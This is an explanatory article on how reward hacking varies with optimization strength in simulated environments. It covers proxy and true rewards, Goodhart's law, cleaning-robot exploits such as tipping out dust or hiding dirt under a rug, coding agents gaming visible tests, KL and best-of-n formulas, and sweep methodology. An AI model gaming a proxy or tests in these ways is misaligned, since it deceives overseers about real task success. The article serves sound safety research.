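# Varying optimization strength in simulations of proxy-reward exploitation

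## What it means to vary optimization strength against a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for what happens. The designer's actual goal is usually hard to write down or measure, so the designer rewards a stand-in, called a proxy. A proxy may work well enough when the agent optimizes it weakly but fail when the agent optimizes it strongly. Researchers can test this by building a small simulated world, giving the agent a reward with a known flaw, and running the simulation many times while changing only the setting that controls how hard the agent optimizes. Such a set of runs is called a sweep.

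A state is the situation at a given moment, such as where a robot stands and which tiles are dirty. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or a probability for each action.

These simulations use two scores. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the experimenter knows it but hides it from the agent. The proxy reward is the imperfect score that the agent optimizes. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built this split into a set of chessboard-like test worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden "performance function". Optimization strength is how far a procedure shifts behaviour towards high proxy reward from a stated starting point, called the base distribution. The base distribution might be random behaviour, human-like behaviour or the output of an untuned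 model.

### A robot that earns points for dust

The standard cautionary example comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook (1995), which considers a vacuuming agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up. They noted that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a similar robot, which earns reward for not seeing any messes and might close its eyes to get it.

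A version small enough to work out by hand shows the role of optimization strength. Suppose a floor has ten dusty patches and a shift lasts 100 steps. In each step, the robot can vacuum one patch, empty its bag, which puts all the dust back where it was, or idle. Each patch it vacuums earns one point of proxy reward. The true reward is the number of steps that end with the whole floor clean. The robot chooses by comparing plans of a fixed length. It prefers to earn points sooner, and it idles when no plan earns any.

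| Steps the robot considers | What it does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idles throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Vacuums ten patches, then idles | 10 | 91 |
| 2 | Vacuums, tips out the bag, vacuums again, and so on | 91 | 9 |

Tipping out the bag earns nothing in itself, so a robot that considers only the next step never does it. For a robot that considers two steps, tipping and then vacuuming earns a point while idling earns none, so it spends the rest of the shift re-cleaning its own mess. Longer plans change nothing, because the robot already collects 91 points, the most possible in 100 steps. The first increase in strength takes the robot from useless to very good, and with the next it finds the exploit, a course of action that the proxy scores far too highly.

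### Reward hacking

Getting a high proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true reward is called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Fix an environment and a set of policies. The proxy and the true reward are *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

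J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is another cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. It may score two cleaning plans equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse plan higher. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2).

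Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Practically every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and add that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition concerns whether any switch between available policies would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It doesn't take optimization strength into account, so a sweep over optimization strength is one way to find out whether a given optimizer, with a given budget, ever makes such a switch.

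Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this definition too strict and defined hacking relative to a base policy instead. Under their definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving. Hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, and makes the base policy's true reward the threshold for calling a result bad.

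Whether an exploit counts as hacking can depend on the choice of threshold. The bag-tipping robot scores 9 on the true reward, far below 91 but above the 0 of a robot that never leaves its dock. If the docked robot is the base policy, the exploit does not push the true reward below the base level, so it is not hacking by the threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues. Anyone running a sweep should therefore compare the true reward with both that of the starting behaviour and the best seen at any strength.

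### Goodhart's law and the curve it suggests

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording mentions degrees of pressure, but in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argued that the importance of the effect depends on how strongly the proxy is optimized.

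Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, predicted that as optimization strength increases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first, peaks, and then falls as the correlation between the two breaks down. The turning point is the optimization strength at which expected true reward peaks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve of this shape in language models of the GPT-3 generation, and that curve has influenced how people picture the problem ever since.

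The curve is a hypothesis, though, and an imperfect proxy does not by itself produce it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, with both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues showed that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true reward:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

When the true reward and the proxy's noise have equal variances, the agent gets half the reward the proxy predicts, but the true reward never falls as optimization gets stronger. For the true reward to peak and then fall, there must be something worse than this kind of noise, such as a region of behaviour where the earlier relation between the two scores no longer holds.

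How often true reward falls under stronger optimization depends on the world and the proxy. When Karwowski and colleagues varied optimization strength in many small simulated worlds, true reward peaked and then dropped in 19.3% of experiments. That figure partly reflects how they generated the worlds and rewards, but it shows that the drop is far from inevitable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies by hand for four richer simulators and found that true reward fell for five of the proxies.

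In theory, the true-reward curve can take several shapes besides the familiar rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that draw several candidate answers and use the proxy to choose among them. The other shapes it lists are steady improvement, immediate decline, and a fall followed by a rise, which it calls "reward grokking". Its theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the curve changes direction at most once, and possibly never. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of these methods. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes related results in which the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If extreme errors are rare relative to extreme true rewards, strong optimization remains useful. As they become more common,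 it becomes useless and then harmful.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, describes a case in which true reward does not rise at all during training. A simulated robot on a five-by-five grid earns proxy reward from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, as the designer wants, or cover it with a rug. Osei first scripted a policy for each behaviour and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their average proxy rewards were nearly equal, at 24.0 for the rug policy and 23.9 for the bin policy, but their average true rewards were 0 and 3.6. Osei then trained an agent on the proxy for 500 episodes. Its true reward stayed near zero throughout, and the trained agent covered dirt and delivered none to the bin.

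Random exploration soon finds the exploit of covering dirt because it takes only one action, while honest cleaning takes a chain of them: go to the dirt, pick it up, go to the bin, drop it. In the dust example above, the exploit needed more foresight than honest cleaning, so a period of useful behaviour came first. The rise-then-fall curve seems to depend on honest improvement being easier to find than the exploit. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) expressed the usual intuition that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. But in their leading example, an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over because that was easier than stacking. Osei trained on a single layout, so the result doesn't show how often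 this happens, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that weak optimization always helps first.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise treats the curve as an illustration and adds a case in which true quality does not change. An automatic change to a language model's instructions raised one score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that the judging model preferred. The system's precision at its actual task, finding defects, stayed the same.

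### Why run this in simulation

Outside a simulation, nobody can plot the true-reward curve directly. Leike and colleagues write that the real performance function exists only implicitly, in the designer's wishes, and that even the designer has no access to it. Human judges can sometimes estimate it, but a sweep needs many measurements. Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive and used a large "gold" reward model instead. In a gridworld, the experimenter writes the true reward in code and computes it exactly for every run.

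Simulation also lets the experimenter restore the same floor, dust and flaw in the proxy, and change only the optimization strength. If the true reward then falls, the change in strength caused the fall. A company that deployed a weak cleaning robot one year and a strong one the next couldn't be sure of the cause, because the houses and owners would have changed too.

A limitation of these simulations is that someone usually built the flaw in on purpose. Varying optimization strength in the rug world can show how behaviour changes when there is a rug, but not how many real proxies have a similar flaw. Flaws are occasionally accidental. Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues trained on the Atari game Riverraid exploited a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, which kept it safe and increased the proxy reward. But such accidents can't be used to estimate how common flaws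 are in real proxies.

### From one maximizer to a family of agents

The simplest agent to put in such a world is a hard-coded maximizer, a program that calculates the expected proxy reward of every available option and picks the one with the highest. It is the proxy-reward version of Russell and Norvig's ideal rational agent, which does whatever it expects to maximize its performance measure. Theorists like the maximizer because its behaviour depends only on the reward and the world.

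An exact maximizer tests only one optimization strength, the maximum. If it exploits the proxy, the experimenter learns that an exploit exists but not how much optimization is needed to find it. A sweep therefore replaces the maximizer with a family of agents that share a world and a proxy but differ in optimization strength. In one family, agents draw increasing numbers of candidate behaviours and keep the one that scores best. In another, they range from random choice to exact maximization, and in a third, they plan further and further ahead. These settings have different units, so researchers often convert them to KL divergence, which measures how far behaviour has moved from the base distribution.

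An experimenter can use such a family to test whether reward hacking begins only past some level of optimization strength. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes methods that assume it does and stop a search before it reaches the range where exploits appear. The assumption could fail, as with Osei's robot, which had no good range to stop in. If it holds, true reward might decline gradually after its peak or drop suddenly in what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

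The other question is whether an agent that stays below that level would be both safe and useful. Safety alone is easy to achieve, as the docked robot shows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some reason to think an agent can be both. It sets out conditions under which a sufficiently capable maximizer of a fixed, outcome-based proxy tends towards catastrophe while random behaviour is harmless, and proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount yields valuable outcomes. Designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the better-scoring part of the base distribution, try to build such a limit into the agent, but the designer still has to find the right amount. In a simulation, the experimenter can read it off the true-reward curve, whereas a designer outside the simulation has only the proxy to go by.

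## Choosing what to vary and measuring it on one scale

Experimenters can vary optimization strength only indirectly, by changing the number of samples, the fraction q that a quantilizer selects from, the temperature of a softened maximizer, the planning depth, the search budget, the number of training steps or the size of the model. Each of these also affects things other than optimization strength.

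### What else changes with each setting

The number of samples is the easiest setting to isolate. When the agent keeps the best-scoring of n candidates, a method called best-of-n, the base and the proxy stay the same at every n, and only the amount of computation increases. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), a gain that looks like better design can come from extra sampling alone, because the same agents and tools score higher under best-of-n than with a single attempt. However, best-of-n can only select from what the base produces, so an exploit that turns up once in a million samples will rarely appear among a thousand.

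In theory, lowering a quantilizer's q changes only how strongly it optimizes, but if the experimenter has a limited sample of base behaviour, it also leaves less data to learn from. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained networks to imitate the top-scoring fraction of human play in three simulated tasks. One of them, Video Pinball, had 380 recorded games, so q = 0.01 leaves about four. A smaller q therefore selects more strictly but also makes the imitation worse, and Carey found no clear trend in Video Pinball's proxy reward as q fell.

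A softened maximizer favours high-scoring options without always taking the best one, and its temperature controls how often it picks a worse one. Karwowski and colleagues used two kinds. One chooses each action with a probability that grows with the action's value, calculated as if all later actions will be optimal. The other maximizes the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The two agents can have different policies at the same temperature. Lowering the temperature also makes behaviour less random, which matters wherever a single mistake can do serious damage.

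Planning depth changes which consequences the agent can consider. The dust robot, for example, found its exploit only once it considered two steps. Deeper planning usually takes much more computation. If the agent plans with a learned model of the world, the model's errors can also build up over more steps, so a deep planner may fail because of bad predictions rather than a bad reward.

A search budget limits how much work a planner may do before each decision, for example how many action sequences it may try in its model. The limit alone is a poor measure of how much optimization takes place. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) compares limits of 576, 1,152 and 2,304 simulated steps per decision. Two families of policies gained substantially at the lowest limit and showed no consistent further gain at the higher ones. The paper also reports how many simulated steps the planner actually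 took, which is good practice. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) covers 16 pairings of a model with a task. In 14 of them, a reduced budget did at most two percentage points worse than the full one. The reduced budgets averaged 30% of the full budget but ranged from 3.3% to 80%.

*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) varies only the number of planner iterations. On a simulated task called Cube, increasing the iterations from 1 to 30 raised the success rate from 3.9% to 7.0% when the planner aimed at the final goal. When it aimed at a learned target instead, the same increase raised the rate from 11.7% to 62.5%.

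*SpecBench* (2026) tracks coding agents step by step as they search for better programs. Longer searches gave the agents more chances to improve genuine solutions, but also to find programs that merely scored well on the tests they could see. The extra search did not reliably remove the reward hacking.

Training steps and model size are the hardest settings to interpret. During training, an agent simultaneously becomes more skilled, visits different parts of its world and moves towards higher proxy reward. A larger model has more skill before any optimization begins, so models of different sizes start from different base distributions. A sweep over model size therefore measures the effects of capability as well as optimization.

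### KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the measure of movement away from the base distribution, has a precise definition. Write π₀(y) for the probability of behaviour y under the base distribution and π(y) for its probability after optimization. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which optimization has made y more likely. The sum averages the logarithm of that factor over the optimized agent's behaviours. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if the optimized agent sometimes does something the base never does.

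The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in work that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, has the simplest conversion. Suppose the base distribution is continuous, so that exactly a fraction q of it scores above some threshold. The quantilizer never picks anything below the threshold, and it makes everything above the threshold 1/q times as likely. The logarithm of the ratio is the same for every behaviour it can pick, so

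KL = ln(1/q).

If the base has only a few distinct behaviours, one of them may straddle the threshold. Carey's definition gives that behaviour the remaining probability, and ln(1/q) becomes an upper bound.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models all optimization as conditioning on the proxy exceeding a threshold, with a higher threshold representing stronger optimization. In effect, this treats every optimizer as a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. The model is convenient for proofs, but best-of-n has no sharp threshold and needs its own formula.

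To derive it, give each behaviour a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the base distribution that scores below it. The ranks of base draws are spread evenly over this interval, with density 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n uⁿ⁻¹. Putting this into the definition gives

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

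because the last integral equals −1/n.

The derivation assumes that two draws never tie. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when each output has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously. Researchers had long applied it to language models too, although their outputs are discrete. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound in the discrete case, since the same output can be drawn more than once. Their example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better one and the KL levels off at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

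The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. A gridworld with few possible routes often doesn't meet this condition. In that case, the experimenter can list the outputs from lowest to highest proxy reward and calculate the distribution exactly. If no two outputs have the same proxy reward, best-of-n returns output i with probability Fᵢⁿ − Fᵢ₋₁ⁿ, where Fᵢ is the total base probability of outputs 1 through i.

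For n = 16, the formula gives a KL of 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has a larger KL of ln 16, or about 2.77 nats. The difference arises because about 36% of the time, none of the draws in best-of-16 falls in the top sixteenth of the base distribution. Yet both methods make a rare exploit at the top of the ranking about 16 times as likely as it was under the base. A quantilizer with the same KL as best-of-16 would have q ≈ 0.16 and would make that exploit only about 6.3 times as likely. So at equal KL, this kind of exploit is about two and a half times as likely under best-of-16 as under a quantilizer.

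In best-of-n sampling, KL grows slowly with n. Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, writing for OpenAI, calculated that reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. In the settings they had studied, reinforcement learning typically reached 10 nats before true reward started to fall.

For a softened maximizer, the conversion depends on the rewards. In its Boltzmann form, the optimized distribution is

π_k(y) = π₀(y) exp(k r̂(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(k r̂(y)).

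Here r̂(y) is the proxy reward of y, and k is the inverse of the temperature. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At k = 0 the agent behaves like the base, and as k grows it settles on whichever of the base's behaviours has the highest proxy reward. Substituting this form into the definition gives

KL = k × (average proxy reward under π_k) − ln Z.

Mroueh notes that this form maximizes reward within a fixed KL limit, so no other distribution gets more proxy reward for the same KL. The value of k means little by itself because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling k.

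Some methods have two settings. Soft best-of-n, studied in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(k r̂). A sweep of such a method should hold either n or k fixed.

### Planning depth and percentiles

Planning depth has no such formula. Quantilizers, best-of-n and the Boltzmann form all reweight the base distribution by score or rank. A planner instead computes its actions from the layout of the world, and planning one step further ahead may change all of them or none.

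Calculating the KL afterwards doesn't help much. For the dust robot, the base could be a robot that chooses uniformly at random between vacuuming, emptying its bag and idling at each step. Each planner follows one fixed sequence of 100 actions, which the random robot produces with probability 1/3¹⁰⁰. The KL is therefore 100 × ln 3, about 110 nats, whether the planner idles all day, cleans the floor or recycles dust. If the base always idles instead, the KL is zero for the idle planner and infinite for the other two.

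It is more informative to report what the planner achieved, meaning its proxy reward and the percentile of that reward among base behaviours. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a percentile measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the share of base behaviours that do at least as well as the agent did, and convert it to bits:

bits = log₂(1 / share).

If one base run in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, the agent has achieved 10 bits of optimization. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes counts for 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. Yudkowsky ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences, which in these simulations means by proxy reward.

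The dust robot shows how much the base matters. A random robot earns about 33 points of proxy reward per shift, because it keeps tipping out dust and picking some of it up again. The one-step planner cleans the floor and stops at 10 points, which is worse than nearly every random run, so it gets 0 bits despite having by far the highest true reward. Compared with an idle robot, its 10 points would be an improvement. The two-step planner earns the maximum of 91 points. Only 48,620 of the 3¹⁰⁰ possible action sequences earn that much, so it gets about 143 bits.

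In most simulations the experimenter can't count the sequences and has to estimate the share that do as well as the agent by running the base many times. If none of 10,000 base runs does as well as the agent, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that the agent achieved more than about 11.7 bits. The base's own average also belongs on the plot, because an unoptimized draw from a continuous base averages 1.44 bits rather than zero.

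Percentiles ignore the size of an improvement. An agent that barely beats every base run gets the same percentile as one that earns ten times as much. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that takes size into account and doesn't find a satisfactory one. One candidate changes drastically when the list of possible outcomes includes an extra terrible one, even if that outcome never happens. In a sweep, the simple remedy is to report the proxy reward next to its percentile.

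A percentile also measures results rather than effort. An agent with a button that brings about its favourite outcome earns a top score just by pressing it. Planning depth is closer to a measure of effort, so a depth sweep should report both depth and percentile.

### Equal KL, unequal exposure to exploits

Wahi constructed an example with five possible outputs and two flawed proxies, small enough to check by hand.

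| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The best output is c. Proxy A overrates d and e, which are rare. Proxy B overrates a, which is worthless and makes up half of the base distribution. Wahi optimized each proxy with the Boltzmann form, raising k from 0 to 20, and with best-of-n, raising n from 1 to 4,096. The next table gives some of these settings, with the exact KL at each.

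| Proxy | Method and setting | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base | 0 | 0.300 | 0.309 |
| A | Best-of-4 | 0.57 | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| A | Best-of-8 | 1.11 | 0.776 | 0.680 |
| A | Boltzmann, k = 6 | 1.15 | 0.785 | 0.666 |
| A | Boltzmann, k = 20 | 2.66 | 0.923 | 0.398 |
| A | Best-of-50 | 2.71 | 0.922 | 0.398 |
| A | Best-of-4,096 | 5.30 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| B | Base | 0 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
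| B | Boltzmann, k = 20 | 0.47 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| B | Best-of-4 | 0.49 | 0.892 | 0.051 |

Under proxy A, both methods first move probability from a to b and c, which raises true reward. It peaks at about 0.666 with the Boltzmann form and 0.680 with best-of-n. Stronger optimization then shifts probability to d and e. True reward falls to 0.398 at the strongest Boltzmann setting and approaches 0.100, the true reward of e, with best-of-n. Under proxy B, the exploit is already common, so both methods lower true reward from the start.

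Best-of-4 shifts behaviour by a KL of about half a nat under either proxy, but the true reward is 0.624 with proxy A and 0.051 with proxy B. The choice of method matters much less here than the choice of proxy. Under proxy A, the Boltzmann form at k = 20 and best-of-50 have nearly the same KL and the same true reward.

Wahi also tested a more restricted method, a rough stand-in for editing a language model's prompt, which can shift probability only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. With proxy A, the method can't concentrate probability on e, and true reward is still 0.603 at the strongest setting. With proxy B, the restriction doesn't help, and true reward drops to 0.042.

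KL does limit the possible damage. Wahi shows that if the proxy's error (its reward minus the true reward) varies by at most M across outputs, optimization can widen the gap between average proxy reward and average true reward by at most M√(KL/2). For best-of-4, this bound is 0.53 under proxy A and 0.47 under proxy B, while the gap actually widens by 0.03 and 0.40. The bound holds in both cases, but you can't tell from it that proxy B is the dangerous one.

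A KL penalty may offer no protection if the proxy's errors are unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are relatively likely, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward under such a penalty while achieving no more true reward than the base policy. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, for which this problem doesn't arise.

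KL is an even poorer measure of optimization strength when comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of reinforcement-learning steps but only with the logarithm of the number of samples in best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to reach the same point on the true-reward curve. This may be partly because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without adding optimization. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is useful for tracking one method but that researchers should not use it to compare methods. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning still reached a higher peak in true reward.

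### What to report

A reader needs four things to interpret a sweep:

- The base distribution, and the true and proxy reward it earns without any optimization. KL and percentiles have no meaning without it.
- The nominal setting, such as n, q, k or planning depth, together with anything else that changed along with it. For a search budget, this includes the work the planner actually did.
- The KL or percentile achieved at each setting. KL suits methods that reweight the base, and the experimenter should calculate it exactly if the world is small enough. Percentiles suit planners.
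- The proxy reward and the true reward, plotted as separate curves. A plot of the gap between them can mislead, because adding a constant to the proxy changes the gap without changing any choice the agent makes. The gap can also widen while the true reward is still rising.

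## Varying the number of samples in best-of-n selection

A best-of-n sweep is easy to interpret. It also takes little compute, because one large batch of outputs is enough to estimate the result at every smaller n.

### Running the sweep

The experimenter needs a generator that samples from the base distribution, a proxy scorer that picks the winner, and a separate scorer for the true reward. The procedure is:

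1. Fix the generator and all its settings, since changing them would change the base distribution.
2. Draw one large pool of N outputs.
3. Give every output a proxy reward and a true reward, and keep the true rewards out of the selection.
4. Use the pool to estimate, for each n, the average proxy reward and average true reward of the best-of-n winner.
5. Plot both against n on a logarithmic axis, and again against KL, which is ln n − (n − 1)/n or, as Beirami and colleagues showed, somewhat less when outputs repeat.

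If the outputs answer different prompts, each prompt needs its own pool, and the experimenter averages the curves at the end.

The obvious way to do step 4 is to pick n outputs from the pool at random, record the winner and repeat many times. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, which describes a language model that answers questions by browsing the web, gave a formula that averages over every possible group of n at once. Write S₁, …, S_N for the pool sorted from lowest to highest proxy reward, and R(Sᵢ) for the true reward of Sᵢ. Then

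estimated true reward at n = Σ wᵢ R(Sᵢ), summing from i = n to N, where wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n).

C(N, n) is the number of groups of n that the pool contains. Output Sᵢ wins when the group includes it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) groups. For example, a pool of five with n = 2 has ten possible pairs. The lowest-ranked output never wins, and the others win 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the pairs, so their weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Replacing R with proxy rewards gives the proxy curve. For large pools the binomial coefficients become very large, so it is easier to start from the top weight, w_N = n/N, and compute the rest in descending order with wᵢ₋₁ = wᵢ(i − n)/(i − 1).

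The estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over all possible pools, but the estimate from a single pool can still be far off. The top-ranked output has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate depends entirely on one output. The pool should therefore be many times larger than the largest n of interest. Neighbouring points on the curve reuse mostly the same outputs, so the curve looks smooth even when it is wrong.

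### A rare exploit, worked through

Suppose that one output in a thousand is an exploit, which scores higher on the proxy than any ordinary output but has a true reward of −3. The true rewards of ordinary outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy ranks these outputs perfectly.

Best-of-n picks the exploit whenever at least one of the n draws is an exploit, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. Otherwise it picks the best of n ordinary outputs. Writing mₙ for the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, the expected true reward is

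0.999ⁿ × mₙ − 3 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| n | KL (nats) | Chance that the exploit wins | Average true reward when it doesn't | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| 70 | 3.26 | 6.8% | 2.38 | 2.01 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | 3.24 | −0.71 |

Expected true reward peaks at about 2.01 near n = 70, where selection picks the exploit only about 7% of the time. That share reaches 50% at n = 693. By n = 717, expected true reward has fallen back to zero, roughly the same as for a single random draw.

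The peak comes early because the gains from extra draws shrink while the risk does not. An additional draw helps if it beats the current best and hurts if it is the exploit. Going from n to n + 1 raises expected true reward as long as

0.999 × (mₙ₊₁ − mₙ) > 0.001 × (mₙ + 3).

The left side is the expected improvement, and the right side is the probability that the new draw is an exploit times the resulting loss. At n = 70 the expected improvement is about 0.0053 and the expected loss is about 0.0054, so the next draw is no longer worth taking.

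The same comparison shows how the peak moves when the exploit changes.

| Base probability of the exploit | Its true reward | n at the peak | Chance that it wins there | Expected true reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3 | 11 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 0.001 | −30 | 15 | 1.5% | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | −3 | about 70 | 7% | 2.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | about 130 | 12% | 2.28 |
| 0.0001 | −3 | about 500 | 5% | 2.74 |

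Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the n at which expected true reward peaks by six or seven. Making the exploit less harmful also increases this n, but by less. An exploit with a true reward of 0 is no worse than the average base output, so in that row expected true reward falls after the peak but never below its starting value. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on the threshold, as it did with the bag-tipping robot.

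Each winner in this example is either a good ordinary output or the exploit, so the average true reward falls gradually only because exploits make up a growing share of the winners. An experimenter who looks at typical winners will therefore notice the problem late. At n = 500, the average has already fallen to 0.66, but the median is still about 2.70. The median drops to −3 at n = 693, where the exploit starts to win more often than not. A sweep should report the average together with the spread, or the share of winners that are exploits.

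As with Wahi's proxy B, the base distribution already contained the exploit, so optimization did not have to produce new behavior to find it.

An experimenter who doesn't know about the exploit could easily miss it, because a pool of 1,000 outputs contains no examples of it 37% of the time. In those cases, the estimated curve keeps rising to about 3.2 at n = 1,000, where the correct value is −0.71. A pool of 10,000 almost always contains some examples, typically between seven and thirteen, but this variation still shifts the estimated chance of picking the exploit at n = 70 by about two percentage points either way. A rising curve from a pool of N outputs is weak evidence about exploits much rarer than one in N.

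### The 2022 gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues ran such a sweep on language models in 2022. A fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges. They used it to score pairs of answers, always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. They then used best-of-n to select answers by proxy reward and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

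With d for the square root of the KL, the gold reward, measured relative to the base model's average, closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b d).

The coefficient a sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The peak is at d = a/(2b) and has height a²/(4b). A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the peak's position, as the maximum score. Larger proxies had smaller b, so more optimization was possible before gold reward began to fall. The size of the model that generated the answers mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold reward, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

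Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The formula does not hold for every proxy, and it fails badly in the rare-exploit example. If a and b are set so that the formula has the same peak as the example, 2.01 at n = 70, it predicts a true reward of about 1.8 at n = 1,000 and a return to zero only at about n = 1.3 million. In the example, true reward is −0.71 at n = 1,000, having crossed zero at n = 717. An experimenter who fitted the formula to results near the peak would therefore underestimate how steeply true reward declines beyond it.

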